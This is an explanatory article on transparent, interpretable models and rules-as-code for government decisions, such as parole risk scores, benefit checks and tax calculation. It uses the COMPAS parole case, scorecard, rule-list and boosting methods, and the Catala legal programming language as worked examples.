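# White-box AI in public decisions: systems that show their data and their logic

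## What does a white-box system show, and to whom?

A white-box system is a computer system whose data and logic people can read and follow, including the officials who use it and the people whose cases it affects. A black box, by contrast, turns facts about a person into a result by steps the person cannot follow. Governments use both kinds to calculate benefits and taxes, choose claims for fraud checks, set penalties and advise on whom to release from prison. Some of these systems apply rules that people wrote by hand, while others apply patterns that a program found in the records of past cases. Supporters of white-box systems want governments to choose them for decisions this important, instead of buying a black box and trying to explain it afterwards.

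A white-box system shows both its data and its logic, but Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner at the Eastern Correctional Facility in upstate New York, could check only the data behind the score that kept him in prison. He had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, but in 2016 the parole board refused to release him because of a high score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to offend again. He found a mistake in one of the answers used to calculate the score. The company that makes COMPAS keeps the weight of each answer secret, so he could not work out how the mistake had affected his score, and he could not persuade anyone to correct it. In 2017 he went back to the board with the same score, argued for release in spite of it, and won. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler describes the case in a New York Times opinion piece, *When a Computer Program Keeps You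 in Jail* (2017), and thinks he might have gone home much earlier if he had been able to examine the logic.

So Rodríguez had the data, though he noticed the error only after the first refusal. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, conclude from his case that seeing the data is not enough without the scoring method. Seeing only the method would have been no more useful to him. New Jersey's parole board had a rule that kept all medical, psychiatric and psychological records from prisoners, even records it relied on. Under that rule, a prisoner with the complete scoring formula would still have had no way to find a false entry in the withheld records. The state's Supreme Court struck the rule down, according to Law360's *NJ High Court Says Inmate Record Ban Violates Constitution*.

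### From answers to a score

The COMPAS form collects 137 inputs, each an answer that gives one piece of data about the case. The program groups the inputs into scales, such as a person's history of violence. It multiplies each scale by a weight, a number that fixes how much the scale counts, and adds up the results. Age and age at first arrest lower the total. The program then converts the total into a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the local population. Rudin and colleagues report that the company's documentation gives the formula in this form, but with the letter "w" in place of each weight's value.

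A threshold is the value above which somebody acts on a score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board treats any score above 6 as high risk and that a prisoner has an 8. If a wrong answer added three points, his correct score is 5 and he is no longer rated high risk. If it added one point, his correct score is 7, which is still high. Rodríguez could not tell whether correcting the wrong answer would change his rating.

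Mistakes of this kind may be common. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that if the people who type in the answers got one in a hundred wrong, more than half of all forms would contain an error. For forms with 137 answers, the figure is about three in four if the errors are independent.

Weights can come from expert judgment or from training data, which are past cases with known outcomes. With training data, a program searches for the weights that would have predicted those outcomes best. Researchers then measure how well the model predicts. A false positive is a person the model flags who does not go on to do what it predicted. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen person who did what the model predicts has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is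 no better than tossing a coin, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

In a hypothetical group of four released prisoners, police later arrest two, who scored 8 and 4, and never arrest the other two, who scored 5 and 2. The arrested person has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of one arrested and one unarrested person, so the AUC is 0.75. If the model flags scores above a threshold of 4, it flags the people who scored 8 and 5, and the person who scored 5 is a false positive. Raising the threshold to 6 would remove that false positive without changing the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

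### Two causes of opacity

A black box, in Rudin's definition, is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of calculation, are usually black boxes because they are too complicated. COMPAS is one mainly because it is proprietary. If its documentation is right, a person who had the weights could calculate its scores by hand. Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that the wide debate over automation in criminal justice has overlooked ownership.

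The remedy for opacity depends on its cause. A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, but a large neural network remains a black box even if an agency publishes all its weights. *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024) also lists a lack of skill as a source of opacity, since most of the people a system affects can't understand its code, even when any programmer could.

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale defines a black box more broadly. His definition, which *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) quotes, also covers systems that run on data the person concerned cannot see. Even a very simple rule is a black box under this definition if it uses closed files like those in New Jersey. This definition fits the Rodríguez case best, and a system would have to fall outside it for a government to call it white-box.

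### What an agency can disclose

The least an agency can disclose is that it uses a system, and California's experience suggests that even this takes effort. A 2023 state law requires a yearly inventory of "high-risk" automated systems, those that assist or replace an official's discretion in decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In 2025 state agencies reported none, although the corrections department gives the vast majority of prisoners a reoffending score, with COMPAS among its tools (CalMatters, 2025). The next inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), listed six systems, including COMPAS. The corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The technology department said that this time it had examined the agencies' answers more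 thoroughly and had met with agencies to question them.

A white-box system next shows its inputs and where each one comes from, such as a questionnaire, a tax file or a police database. California's law requires part of this, namely the kinds of personal data that a high-risk system uses. A list of inputs can be informative even without their weights. For example, the COMPAS form has a question about how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, which Rudin and colleagues regard as a direct stand-in for socioeconomic status.

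The general logic is the set of rules, weights and thresholds that apply to everyone. A description in words is a weak substitute for it. The COMPAS documentation describes the effect of age as the same for each additional year. Rudin and colleagues plotted scores from Broward County, Florida, against age, and looked at the lowest score for each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history. Those points lay on a curve, not the straight line that the documentation implies. Each year of age lowered the general score by about 0.056 points up to the age of 33, and by only 0.021 points after 50. The researchers call this a conjecture, because only the company could confirm it.

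An agency can also disclose the steps in one person's case: the values it entered, the weight on each, the running total and the threshold. Rodríguez lacked this information. To provide it, the agency must keep a decision record, which stores the inputs, the version of the rules or model, the steps and the result.

Source code, the full text of a program, lets an expert check whether the software works as described. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the code of a program for analyzing mixtures of several people's DNA. Garrett and Rudin recount that a series of doubts about the program's accuracy then came to light, and that it went out of use.

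Aula and Erkkilä distinguish training data from the operational data behind each decision. Of the things a white-box system can show, training data are the furthest removed from the individual case. Experts can search them for gaps and biases that would produce systematic mistakes. But access to training data gives a citizen no means of redress, and the volume of data can even hide which facts mattered.

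### What each reader needs

A caseworker, the official who uses the result, needs to know the inputs, the general logic and, most of all, what the system leaves out. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. In the Florida data, a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier crimes received a 1, the lowest possible score. A judge who assumed that score reflected the kidnapping charge would be badly wrong. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) add that an explanation has to fit the way a professional already reaches decisions, and that users need training to judge how far to rely on it.

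An affected person needs to see the inputs and steps in their own case early enough to correct them. In New Jersey, no advocate could recall the parole board releasing such records without a court order, and the orders came after the board had refused parole. The person also needs the official's own reasons, because a score may not decide the outcome. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021) examined parole interviews in New York for the Vera Institute of Justice. In 90 percent of the sample, the New York board refused parole at least partly because of the original crime, and it also refused people with low COMPAS scores. Even a perfect account of the score would have explained very little about why those people were refused. The score itself also remained closed, and in 2023 the law professor Martha Rayner was still criticizing the lack of transparency around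 the board's version of COMPAS in a newspaper commentary that Fordham Law (2023) publicized.

A court has to decide whether the right rule was applied to the right facts. To do that, it needs to see the system's general logic and the steps in the case, as well as the code if the parties disagree about what the program does. Some courts have accepted much less. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence that relied in part on COMPAS, because the defendant knew which factors the program considered and could check his own answers. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that nobody could check whether COMPAS handled those factors in a statistically sound way. In 2022, the highest court in Massachusetts heard a challenge from a prisoner named Rodriguez (not Glenn Rodríguez), whose parole board would not reveal whether or how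 its risk tool accounted for his age or good behavior. The court held that it could review whether the board had considered certain factors but not how, according to *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Sidesteps Important Algorithmic Justice Issue* (2022) by EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case. Neither ruling let the prisoner see the tool's logic, which is what Glenn Rodríguez had needed.

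Outside auditors study many cases at once. They can usually do without names, but they need inputs and results in bulk, the system's general logic and, if the model learned from past cases, its training data. Rudin and colleagues lacked most of this. They had none of the 12 COMPAS questions on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse, so they could estimate the effect of age fairly well but little else. Auditors with no access at all can still compare a system's results across groups of people, as Aula and Erkkilä describe. This can reveal a bias but often leaves the cause uncertain.

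### Kinds of system

How much an agency can show depends on the system it has built or bought. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes.

Hand-coded systems, such as the benefits platforms of Florida and Texas, apply rules that people wrote as code. Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, in a form that experts can inspect. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has one that scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and auditors can read every weight. In black-box systems, such as deep neural networks, even experts cannot follow what the model has learned, so they have to test its behavior from outside.

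General-purpose systems, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, are black boxes trained on broad material, usually by an outside company, before anyone adapts them to a task. New York City built its MyCity chatbot on such models, and some of the chatbot's answers wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Agentic systems, the newest class, are general-purpose systems that also take actions over many steps with some autonomy.

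Only hand-coded and glass-box systems can be white-box in the full sense, and not all of them are. Thousands of interlocking rules, or a regression with thousands of variables, can be too complex for anyone to follow. The typology also sorts systems mainly by complexity, so COMPAS, if it really is a weighted sum, would sit near the Allegheny model even though Rodríguez could not see any of its weights.

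The word "AI" covers all five classes, and researchers often do not say which one they mean. Rystrøm and colleagues coded 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. For 50 of them (55 percent), the team could not tell what kind of system the paper was about. In 31 percent, the researchers motivated their work with one kind of system but studied another, for instance by opening with the dangers of opaque risk scores and then examining a rule-based calculator. In 41 percent, the conclusions went beyond what the system studied could support. A second coder reviewed each recorded fault and could remove faults but not add any, so the true rates may be higher. But that coder knew a colleague had already found something wrong, and the team did not measure how often two coders working separately would agree. Even allowing for this, a claim that "AI" makes government decisions opaque,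 or that citizens distrust "AI", may rest on evidence about a hand-written eligibility rule, a neural network or a chatbot, and in about half of these papers a reader cannot tell which.

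## How can a model learned from data show its own workings?

A model learned from data can show its workings if, before training, its designers choose a readable form, such as a sum of a few weights or a short list of if-then rules. Training then finds the best weights or rules of that form. Researchers have no agreed definition of a readable model, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), but they generally accept regressions, scoring systems, rule lists and decision trees if they are small.

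### Logistic regression

Logistic regression is the method behind the child-welfare model in Allegheny County, and France's family benefits agency has used it to choose claims for checks. It works with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 20 percent chance means odds of 0.25, or one to four. The model is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the total is the log-odds:

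log-odds = starting value + weight 1 × input 1 + weight 2 × input 2 + …

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, so a plain sum can produce them. A second formula turns the sum into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds))

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Adding to the logarithm of a number multiplies the number itself. If a yes-or-no input has a weight of 0.7, a "yes" therefore multiplies the odds by exp(0.7), or about 2. This factor is the input's odds ratio. Because it applies to the odds rather than the probability, an odds ratio of 2 raises a 10 percent chance to 18 percent and a 50 percent chance to 67 percent. It means roughly "twice as likely" only when the outcome is rare.

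Training usually means maximum likelihood, in which the program picks the weights that make the outcomes in the training data as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing the logistic loss, which gives each past case a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Suppose the model gave a benefit claim a 73 percent chance of containing an error. If the claim did contain one, the penalty is 0.31, and if it did not, the penalty is 1.31. As *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) explains, the total loss is a smooth, convex function of the weights. It is shaped like a bowl, so a computer can find the bottom quickly.

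*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) gives a small real example from intensive care, where doctors use recordings of brain activity to judge which patients will have a seizure. A patient's score starts at −2.35. It goes up by 0.91 if the recording shows any of three patterns, by 0.03 if the patient has had a seizure before, and by 0.61 for each unit of one pattern's frequency. A patient with one of the patterns, a frequency of 2 and no earlier seizure scores −0.22, which corresponds to a seizure risk of about 45 percent. This calculation is easy to follow, but few people could do it at a bedside without a calculator.

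### Points cards

A scoring system, or points card, allows only small whole numbers as weights. In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published one for predicting parole violations. Some cards involve no training. For example, a panel of experts chose both the inputs and the points of CHADS2, a card that doctors use to assess the risk of stroke.

The card below is invented. It estimates the probability that a check will find an overpayment, and a benefits office uses it to choose which files to check.

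| Input | Points if true |
|---|---|
| Declared income is lower than the employer's figure | 2 |
| Nobody has reviewed the file for two years | 1 |
| Someone joined or left the household in the past year | 1 |

The office converts the total with the formula probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(points − 3))).

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an overpayment | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

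This is a logistic regression with a starting value of −3 and weights of 2, 1 and 1. Each point multiplies the odds by e, so the income input, which is worth two points, has an odds ratio of about 7.4.

Suppose the office checks every file with 3 points or more. All three inputs are true for one claimant, so she has 4 points and a probability of 73 percent, and the office selects her file. She then shows that the employer reported another person's wages under her number. Once the office corrects that input, she has 2 points and a probability of 27 percent, too few points for a check. If the mistake had been in the household input, the correction would have left her with 3 points, and the office would still have checked her file. She can work out both results on paper before she asks the office for anything, which Glenn Rodríguez could not do with his COMPAS score.

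The usual way to make such a card is to fit a logistic regression and round the weights, which can make the predictions much worse. Ustun and Rudin tried it on records of 22,530 released prisoners, with a limit of five inputs. Plain rounding turned every weight below 0.5 into zero, which left only one input and an AUC of 0.555, barely better than chance. Scaling up the weights before rounding, so that the largest became 5, kept the ranking mostly intact, with an AUC of 0.692. But it pushed the probabilities toward 0 and 100 percent, and on average they differed from the observed rates by 24 percentage points. In a dataset about telephone marketing, plain rounding removed every input, so the card gave everybody the same probability of 11.9 percent.

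RiskSLIM, the method that Ustun and Rudin propose, looks for the best whole numbers directly. It minimizes

logistic loss + C × number of inputs with points

over cards whose points are whole numbers, for instance from −5 to 5. The constant C is the price of an input: an extra input has to reduce the loss by more than C to earn a place on the card. On the prisoner data, RiskSLIM reached an AUC of 0.699, and its probabilities were off by only 2.4 points on average. The card gives one point for two or more earlier arrests, another for five or more, one for an earlier arrest under a local ordinance and one for release at a young age. It takes a point away from people aged 40 or over.

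The restriction to whole numbers makes the search much harder, because the values that fit the data best are almost never whole numbers. RiskSLIM divides the possible scorecards into regions and calculates a limit on how good any card in a region could be. If it has already found a card that beats the limit, it drops the whole region. It also reports the optimality gap, which is the most that any other card could improve on the best one found so far. In tests on six datasets, with 20 minutes for each, the gap reached zero on two but was still 28 percent on a third, a collection of spam emails.

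A small gap is useful when people negotiate what a card should look like. Massachusetts General Hospital wanted a seizure card that used at most four inputs, never lowered the risk because of an earlier seizure, and met several other conditions. Cards made by rounding that met all the conditions had AUCs of about 0.75 at best, and a hospital might have concluded that its conditions were reducing accuracy. RiskSLIM found a card that met them with an AUC of 0.801, and proved that no other such card had a lower training loss. A fifth input would have raised the AUC to 0.816, but the team decided the gain was not worth the extra time for doctors. A government could add legal requirements to the search in the same way and see how much each one reduces accuracy. The possible conditions that Ustun and Rudin list include a limit on how much the rate of positive predictions may differ between two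 groups.

RiskSLIM becomes slow when there are many inputs, and later methods mostly address speed or change the goal. *FasterRisk* (2022) returns a collection of good cards instead of one. *Buffered AUC maximization* maximizes a close substitute for the AUC and limits the number of questions on a card, which differs from limiting the inputs because one question about age can produce several lines of points. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) uses boosting, which adds small rules one after another to reduce the remaining errors. On classification tasks, its cards had 60 percent fewer rules on average than those from AutoScore, an established tool based on regression.

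### Rule lists and trees

A rule list has no arithmetic. The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that fits. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, learned this one from the Florida COMPAS data, to predict whether a person would offend again within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
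2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offenses, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offenses, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The first rule treats a man of 19 differently from a woman of 19 with the same record, and anyone who objects to that can see it immediately. Corrections also work differently than on a points card. If a man of 30 has four earlier offenses on file, removing one that belongs to somebody else changes his "yes" to a "no", but if he has six, removing one does not change the answer.

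Their algorithm, CORELS, gives every possible list a total to minimize:

share of past cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, a new rule is worth adding only if it prevents mistakes in more than 1 percent of the cases. Every rule in the best list therefore covers at least 1 percent of the cases, so the list cannot contain a rule made for one unusual person.

Checking every list would take far too long, because a hundred candidate rules can be ordered into about nine billion lists of five. CORELS uses branch and bound, which rules out large groups of lists together. Suppose there are 1,000 past cases, and the best list so far has three rules and makes 320 mistakes. Its total is 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. The program then considers two rules that could open a new list, and finds that they misjudge 340 of the people they cover. Later rules apply only to people the first two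 did not cover, so they cannot correct any of those mistakes. Every list that opens with this pair therefore has a total of at least 0.34 + 0.02 = 0.36, and the program can discard them all. Once it has examined or discarded every list, it has proved that none is better than the best one it found. In tests, CORELS generally found the best list within seconds and needed about ten minutes to prove that it was the best.

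The certificate covers only the training data, the supplied candidate rules and the chosen λ, and it doesn't guarantee anything about next year's cases. Angelino and colleagues also warn against making policy with these lists. The lists don't describe causes, and the total counts a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad, although in a benefits office the two mistakes harm different people.

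A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, and each answer leads to another question or to a final group, called a leaf. Since the 1980s most programs have built trees greedily: they choose the question that looks best at the top, then the best question for each branch, and never revise earlier choices. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, object that nobody can tell how far such a tree is from the best one. Their algorithm, GOSDT, minimizes the error plus a penalty for each leaf. It searches by branch and bound, and when different questions lead to the same group of people, it solves the problem for that group only once. It can also minimize measures other than the error rate. This matters when the outcome is rare, because a tree that flags no files is 98 percent accurate if 2 percent of them contain a mistake.

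Earlier studies cited in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) found that optimal trees are on average one or two percentage points more accurate than greedy ones, and as many as ten points more accurate on some datasets. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues found that greedy choices reduce accuracy mostly near the top of a tree and very little near the leaves. Their program therefore searches thoroughly only at the top, which makes it over 100 times faster than the best exact methods with a negligible loss of accuracy. An agency with an ordinary computer can now get a small tree that is close to the best possible, so it has less reason to accept a large, poorly optimized one.

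A tree can also put the most serious cases first. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) describes trees in which the leaves that branch off along any path must go from higher risk to lower risk. High-risk cases usually need only a few questions, so the people an agency is most likely to act against get the shortest explanations. The paper's program returns every falling tree that performs almost as well as the best one. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Babbar, Boner and colleagues expect the choice to help experts, who could look for a tree that makes sense to them instead of repeatedly requesting changes to a single tree.

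Some trees choose an action instead of predicting an outcome. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) uses Swiss administrative data to train trees that assign unemployed people to programs such as computer courses or vocational training. Training selects the tree whose assignments should lead to the most employment. The researchers also wanted the assignments to be independent of sensitive characteristics such as gender, which a readable tree does not guarantee. They adjusted the inputs to remove the connection, but the tree's questions then used adjusted values that readers could not interpret, so they added a step that translates the questions back into the original inputs. The fairness requirement reduced average employment chances only slightly, though some groups gained from it and others lost.

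### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

Rules and points divide people at sharp limits. On the invented card, a file that nobody has reviewed for 23 months gets no point and one at 24 months gets a full point. An additive model uses a curve for each input instead:

score = starting value + curve 1(input 1) + curve 2(input 2) + …

For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is the log-odds, and the model is a logistic regression if every curve is a straight line. A single weight cannot express some curves, such as the effect of age on COMPAS scores that Rudin and colleagues reconstructed.

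Statisticians introduced additive models in the 1980s. The version governments are most likely to meet today is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). Amsterdam chose an EBM for a trial model to select welfare applications for investigation. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) presents the first implementation, which Microsoft released as free software.

An EBM starts with a flat curve for each input and adjusts the curves in rounds. In each round, the program goes through the inputs one at a time. For each input, it fits a very small tree to the model's remaining errors and adds a small fraction of the result to that input's curve. Because the steps are so small, the order of the inputs hardly matters, but training can take as many as ten thousand iterations, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). The program trains several models this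 way on different samples of the data and averages their curves, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes. It also shifts each curve so that its average is zero. A positive value then means that the input raises this person's score compared with the average case.

After training, each curve is a table in which the program looks up a value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the starting value is −1.5. A claimant's file has gone 30 months without a review (+0.6), her declared income is 200 euros below her employer's figure (+0.9), and she lives in a household of four (−0.2). The total is −0.2, which corresponds to a probability of 45 percent. If the income difference turns out to be an error, the correct value of zero contributes −0.4 instead of +0.9, so the total falls to −1.5 and the probability to 18 percent. The claimant can see these contributions in a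 bar chart, and an auditor can see the complete curves.

Sometimes the effect of one input depends on another. A change in the household might matter a lot if nobody has reviewed the file for years, but hardly at all if someone reviewed it last month. An EBM can include terms for such pairs of inputs, shown as colored maps instead of curves. The program ranks the possible pairs, and the user decides how many to keep, as *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) describes for a model of earthquake damage.

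Pairs make corrections harder to follow, because one wrong input can affect its own curve and several maps. They also make the curves ambiguous, because the program could subtract 0.3 from part of the income curve and add it back in a map that includes income without changing any prediction. The published curve would look different, and a reader might conclude that income mattered less. According to *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023), EBMs deal with this through a step called purification, which moves everything that belongs to a single input into that input's own curve. An agency that publishes curves from other software should check that the software does something similar.

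In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the maps in existing models are too jagged to interpret or to compare with what experts know. BAM allows only one shape for each pair, a smooth hill or valley described by eight numbers: its height, the two coordinates of its center, its angle and its width in four directions. In an example about passengers on the Titanic, the whole model consists of three such shapes and a starting value. For one passenger, these add up to −1.92, which corresponds to a 13 percent chance of survival, and almost all of the total comes from one shape. This simplicity made BAM less accurate than an EBM with pairs on five of the six datasets that Koike tried. To make the additive model readable, *FlagGAM* (2026) builds it out of rules instead.

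### Concept bottleneck models

All of these models need inputs that fit in a table. A scanned letter or a photograph of a damaged house does not, and usually only a neural network can process it. A concept bottleneck model splits the work in two:

concepts = network(letter or image)

result = readable formula(concepts)

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network estimates a set of concepts that people have named in advance, and a formula calculates the result from those estimates alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues named the design in a 2020 paper that used knee X-rays as one example. The network estimated signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs, and a second step calculated the severity of arthritis from them. Developers have since applied the idea to language models.

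Training requires past cases in which people have recorded both the concepts and the outcome, and recording the concepts can be expensive. In one common version, the program minimizes its errors in predicting the outcome plus a constant times its errors in predicting the concepts. If the constant is small, the program may predict outcomes well but concepts poorly.

A housing office might use such a model to sort letters from applicants by urgency, with concepts such as "the landlord has ended the lease" and "there are children in the home". The caseworker sees the network's estimate for each concept and its weight in the formula. If an estimate is wrong, the caseworker can enter the right value, and the formula recalculates the result. The system is not fully white-box, because nobody can follow how the network derives the estimates from the letter. But a person can check the estimates against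 the letter, which is often enough to correct a mistake.

This works only if each concept's value measures what its name suggests, and researchers have found that it may not. The network usually gives the formula a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. During training, small differences between these numbers can pick up other information that helps predict the outcome, so the value for "children in the home" might partly reflect the applicant's handwriting. Rounding the numbers to yes or no before they reach the formula removes much of this leakage but makes the predictions somewhat less accurate.

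### Where the workings mislead

Even a correct and complete display of a model can mislead a reader. The most common cause is correlated inputs, which tend to occur together. Suppose an office adds late forms and missed appointments to its card, and nearly everyone who has one also has the other. A card that gives 2 points for late forms and none for missed appointments produces almost the same totals as one that gives 1 point for each. So does a card that gives 3 points for late forms and −1 for missed appointments, on which missing an appointment seems to count in a person's favor. The three cards give different totals only for the few people with just one of the two problems, and the training data may contain too few of them to show which card is right.

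Ustun and Rudin ran into this problem in practice when groups of redundant inputs gave them several equally good solutions and slowed the search. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) similarly reports that two kinds of regression and a points card predicted about equally well, although their weights were very different. A published weight therefore shows reliably what the model will do with an input, but it is a poor guide to how much that input matters in the world. An odds ratio has the same weakness, because it compares two people who differ in only one input, and there may be hardly any such pairs when inputs are closely correlated.

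If several cards predict equally well but select different people, an agency can't use accuracy to justify choosing one over the others, and it needs another reason that it can state publicly. Methods that return a collection of good models at least make the alternatives visible.

A model can also have too many terms to follow, even if each one is easy to read. In the seizure study, the best logistic regression without any limits used 29 inputs. Each weight was as easy to read as on a card with four, but few people could keep the whole model in mind. EBMs can grow much larger. Koike's comparison used the software's default of five pairs for each input, so a dataset with 13 inputs could produce 65 maps as well as 13 curves. EBMs can also include terms for three inputs at once, and according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, the overview of the model does not display them. An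 agency that buys an EBM should ask how many terms it has, because an EBM isn't necessarily small enough for people to understand.

Finally, a model can be readable while its inputs are not. Suppose the benefits office replaces the first line of its card with "the contractor's fraud score is above 80: 2 points". The card still has three lines, and the arithmetic is just as simple. But the claimant who cleared her name by pointing to another person's wages could no longer do so. She would know how many points the contractor's score had added but not what had gone into it, so she couldn't show that it was wrong.

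## How can legal rules become code that people can check?

Many public decisions require no prediction. When a benefits office compares an applicant's income with a limit, it applies a rule that a legislature or ministry has already written, so it needs no training data. Rules as code is the practice of writing legal rules as a program that people can run and compare with the legal text. The OECD's *Cracking the Code* describes a more ambitious form, in which governments publish an official version of their rules for computers.

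Turning legal rules into code that people can check suits laws that describe a calculation, such as those on taxes, pensions and family benefits. Even for these laws, the usual way of programming them is error-prone. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) describe how French agencies divide the work. Lawyers write a detailed description of the rules in ordinary French, and programmers turn it into code, often without ever looking at the statute. Staff at one large administration said in interviews that the description was often insufficient or ambiguous, so programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. The lawyers also wrote the test cases, but tight budgets limited how many they could write. Mistakes can then reach the people who depend on the money. France tried three times to modernize its military payroll, which has 174 bonuses and supplements. Some families received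 a paycheck of 3 cents, and others learned years later that they owed the state huge sums. The state eventually scrapped the system.

### From an article to a trace

Suppose that a region pays a heating subsidy under two invented articles. Article 1 gives it to anyone whose monthly income does not exceed $1,200, and Article 2 raises the limit to $1,600 for people who receive a state pension. (Spain's BOSCO program applies rules of this general kind to discounts on electricity bills.)

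A lawyer and a programmer first define the inputs. This already takes some legal work, because Article 1 doesn't specify whether income means income before or after tax. Once they have settled that, they need two inputs: the monthly income, which is an amount of money, and whether the person receives a state pension, which is true or false. They then write the code for each article directly below its text. In Catala, a programming language for law, the result looks like this, apart from some opening declarations:

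```
Article 1. A person may receive the heating subsidy if their
monthly income does not exceed $1,200.

    definition income_limit equals $1,200

    rule eligible under condition
      monthly_income <= income_limit
    consequence fulfilled

Article 2. For a person who receives a state pension, the limit
in Article 1 is $1,600.

    exception definition income_limit under condition
      receives_state_pension
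    consequence equals $1,600
```

The symbol "<=" means "less than or equal to", and the word "exception" gives the pensioners' limit priority over the general one. Next, the lawyer works out some cases by hand, and the programmer checks that the program gives the same answers. The most useful cases lie right at the limits:

| Monthly income | State pension | Correct result | A mistake this case would reveal |
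|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | No | Eligible | "Less than" instead of "less than or equal to" |
| $1,201 | No | Not eligible | The pensioners' limit applies to everyone |
| $1,600 | Yes | Eligible | The program ignores Article 2 |
| $1,601 | Yes | Not eligible | Pensioners have no limit at all |

Now a pensioner with an income of $1,450 applies. A trace is a list of the steps the program took in one case, and hers could look like this:

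```
monthly_income          $1,450   input from the tax office
receives_state_pension  true     input from the pension office
income_limit            $1,600   Article 2, exception to Article 1
eligible                true     Article 1: $1,450 <= $1,600
```

Her income is $250 above the general limit, and the third line shows why she qualifies anyway. If the pension office had wrongly recorded that she had no pension, that line would show the $1,200 limit from Article 1, and the program would refuse her. She could see which input was wrong and that correcting it would change the result. She could also check the $1,600 figure against Article 2. The office has to keep the trace in the decision record so that she can make these checks later.

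### The French income-tax program

Most government code is much harder to compare with the law. The French tax authority, the DGFiP, has published code for the program that calculates income tax. The system dates from 1990 and has about 80,000 lines in M, a language that only the authority uses, and 6,000 lines in the common language C. Denis Merigoux, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, shows a 17-line excerpt in his slides *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (2022). The excerpt is full of names such as FLAG_TRTARDIF_R and RDSBASE_REF and mentions no article of law. One article can also correspond to several formulas in different parts of the program. Anyone can download the code, but very few taxpayers, or even lawyers, could use it to check a tax bill.

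Publishing the code did help experts. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes how researchers reverse-engineered the exact meaning of M and wrote Mlang, a free program that translates M into modern languages such as Python. Mlang also replaced the manual workarounds in C. Even with public code, the researchers needed the DGFiP's help to confirm that Mlang gave the right results, because they checked it against the authority's private test cases. The DGFiP then began to move its production system to Mlang. Mlang makes the old program easier to run and study, but it doesn't put each formula next to the article it implements.

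### Catala

Merigoux and others developed the programming language Catala with lawyers, who chose many of its keywords, and built it around the way statutes combine general rules and exceptions. Their main example is Section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts profit from the sale of a home, up to a general cap of $250,000, if the seller owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. A later paragraph raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and another cancels the exemption for people who already used it within the past two years, so someone who reads only the first paragraph will get many cases wrong.

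In Catala, each value has a general definition and can have any number of exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. To find the value, the program checks the exceptions first:

- If exactly one exception applies, it uses that exception's value.
- If no exception applies but the general condition is true, it uses the general value.
- If no exception applies and the general condition is false, the definition gives no value.
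- If two or more exceptions apply and none has priority, it stops and reports a conflict.

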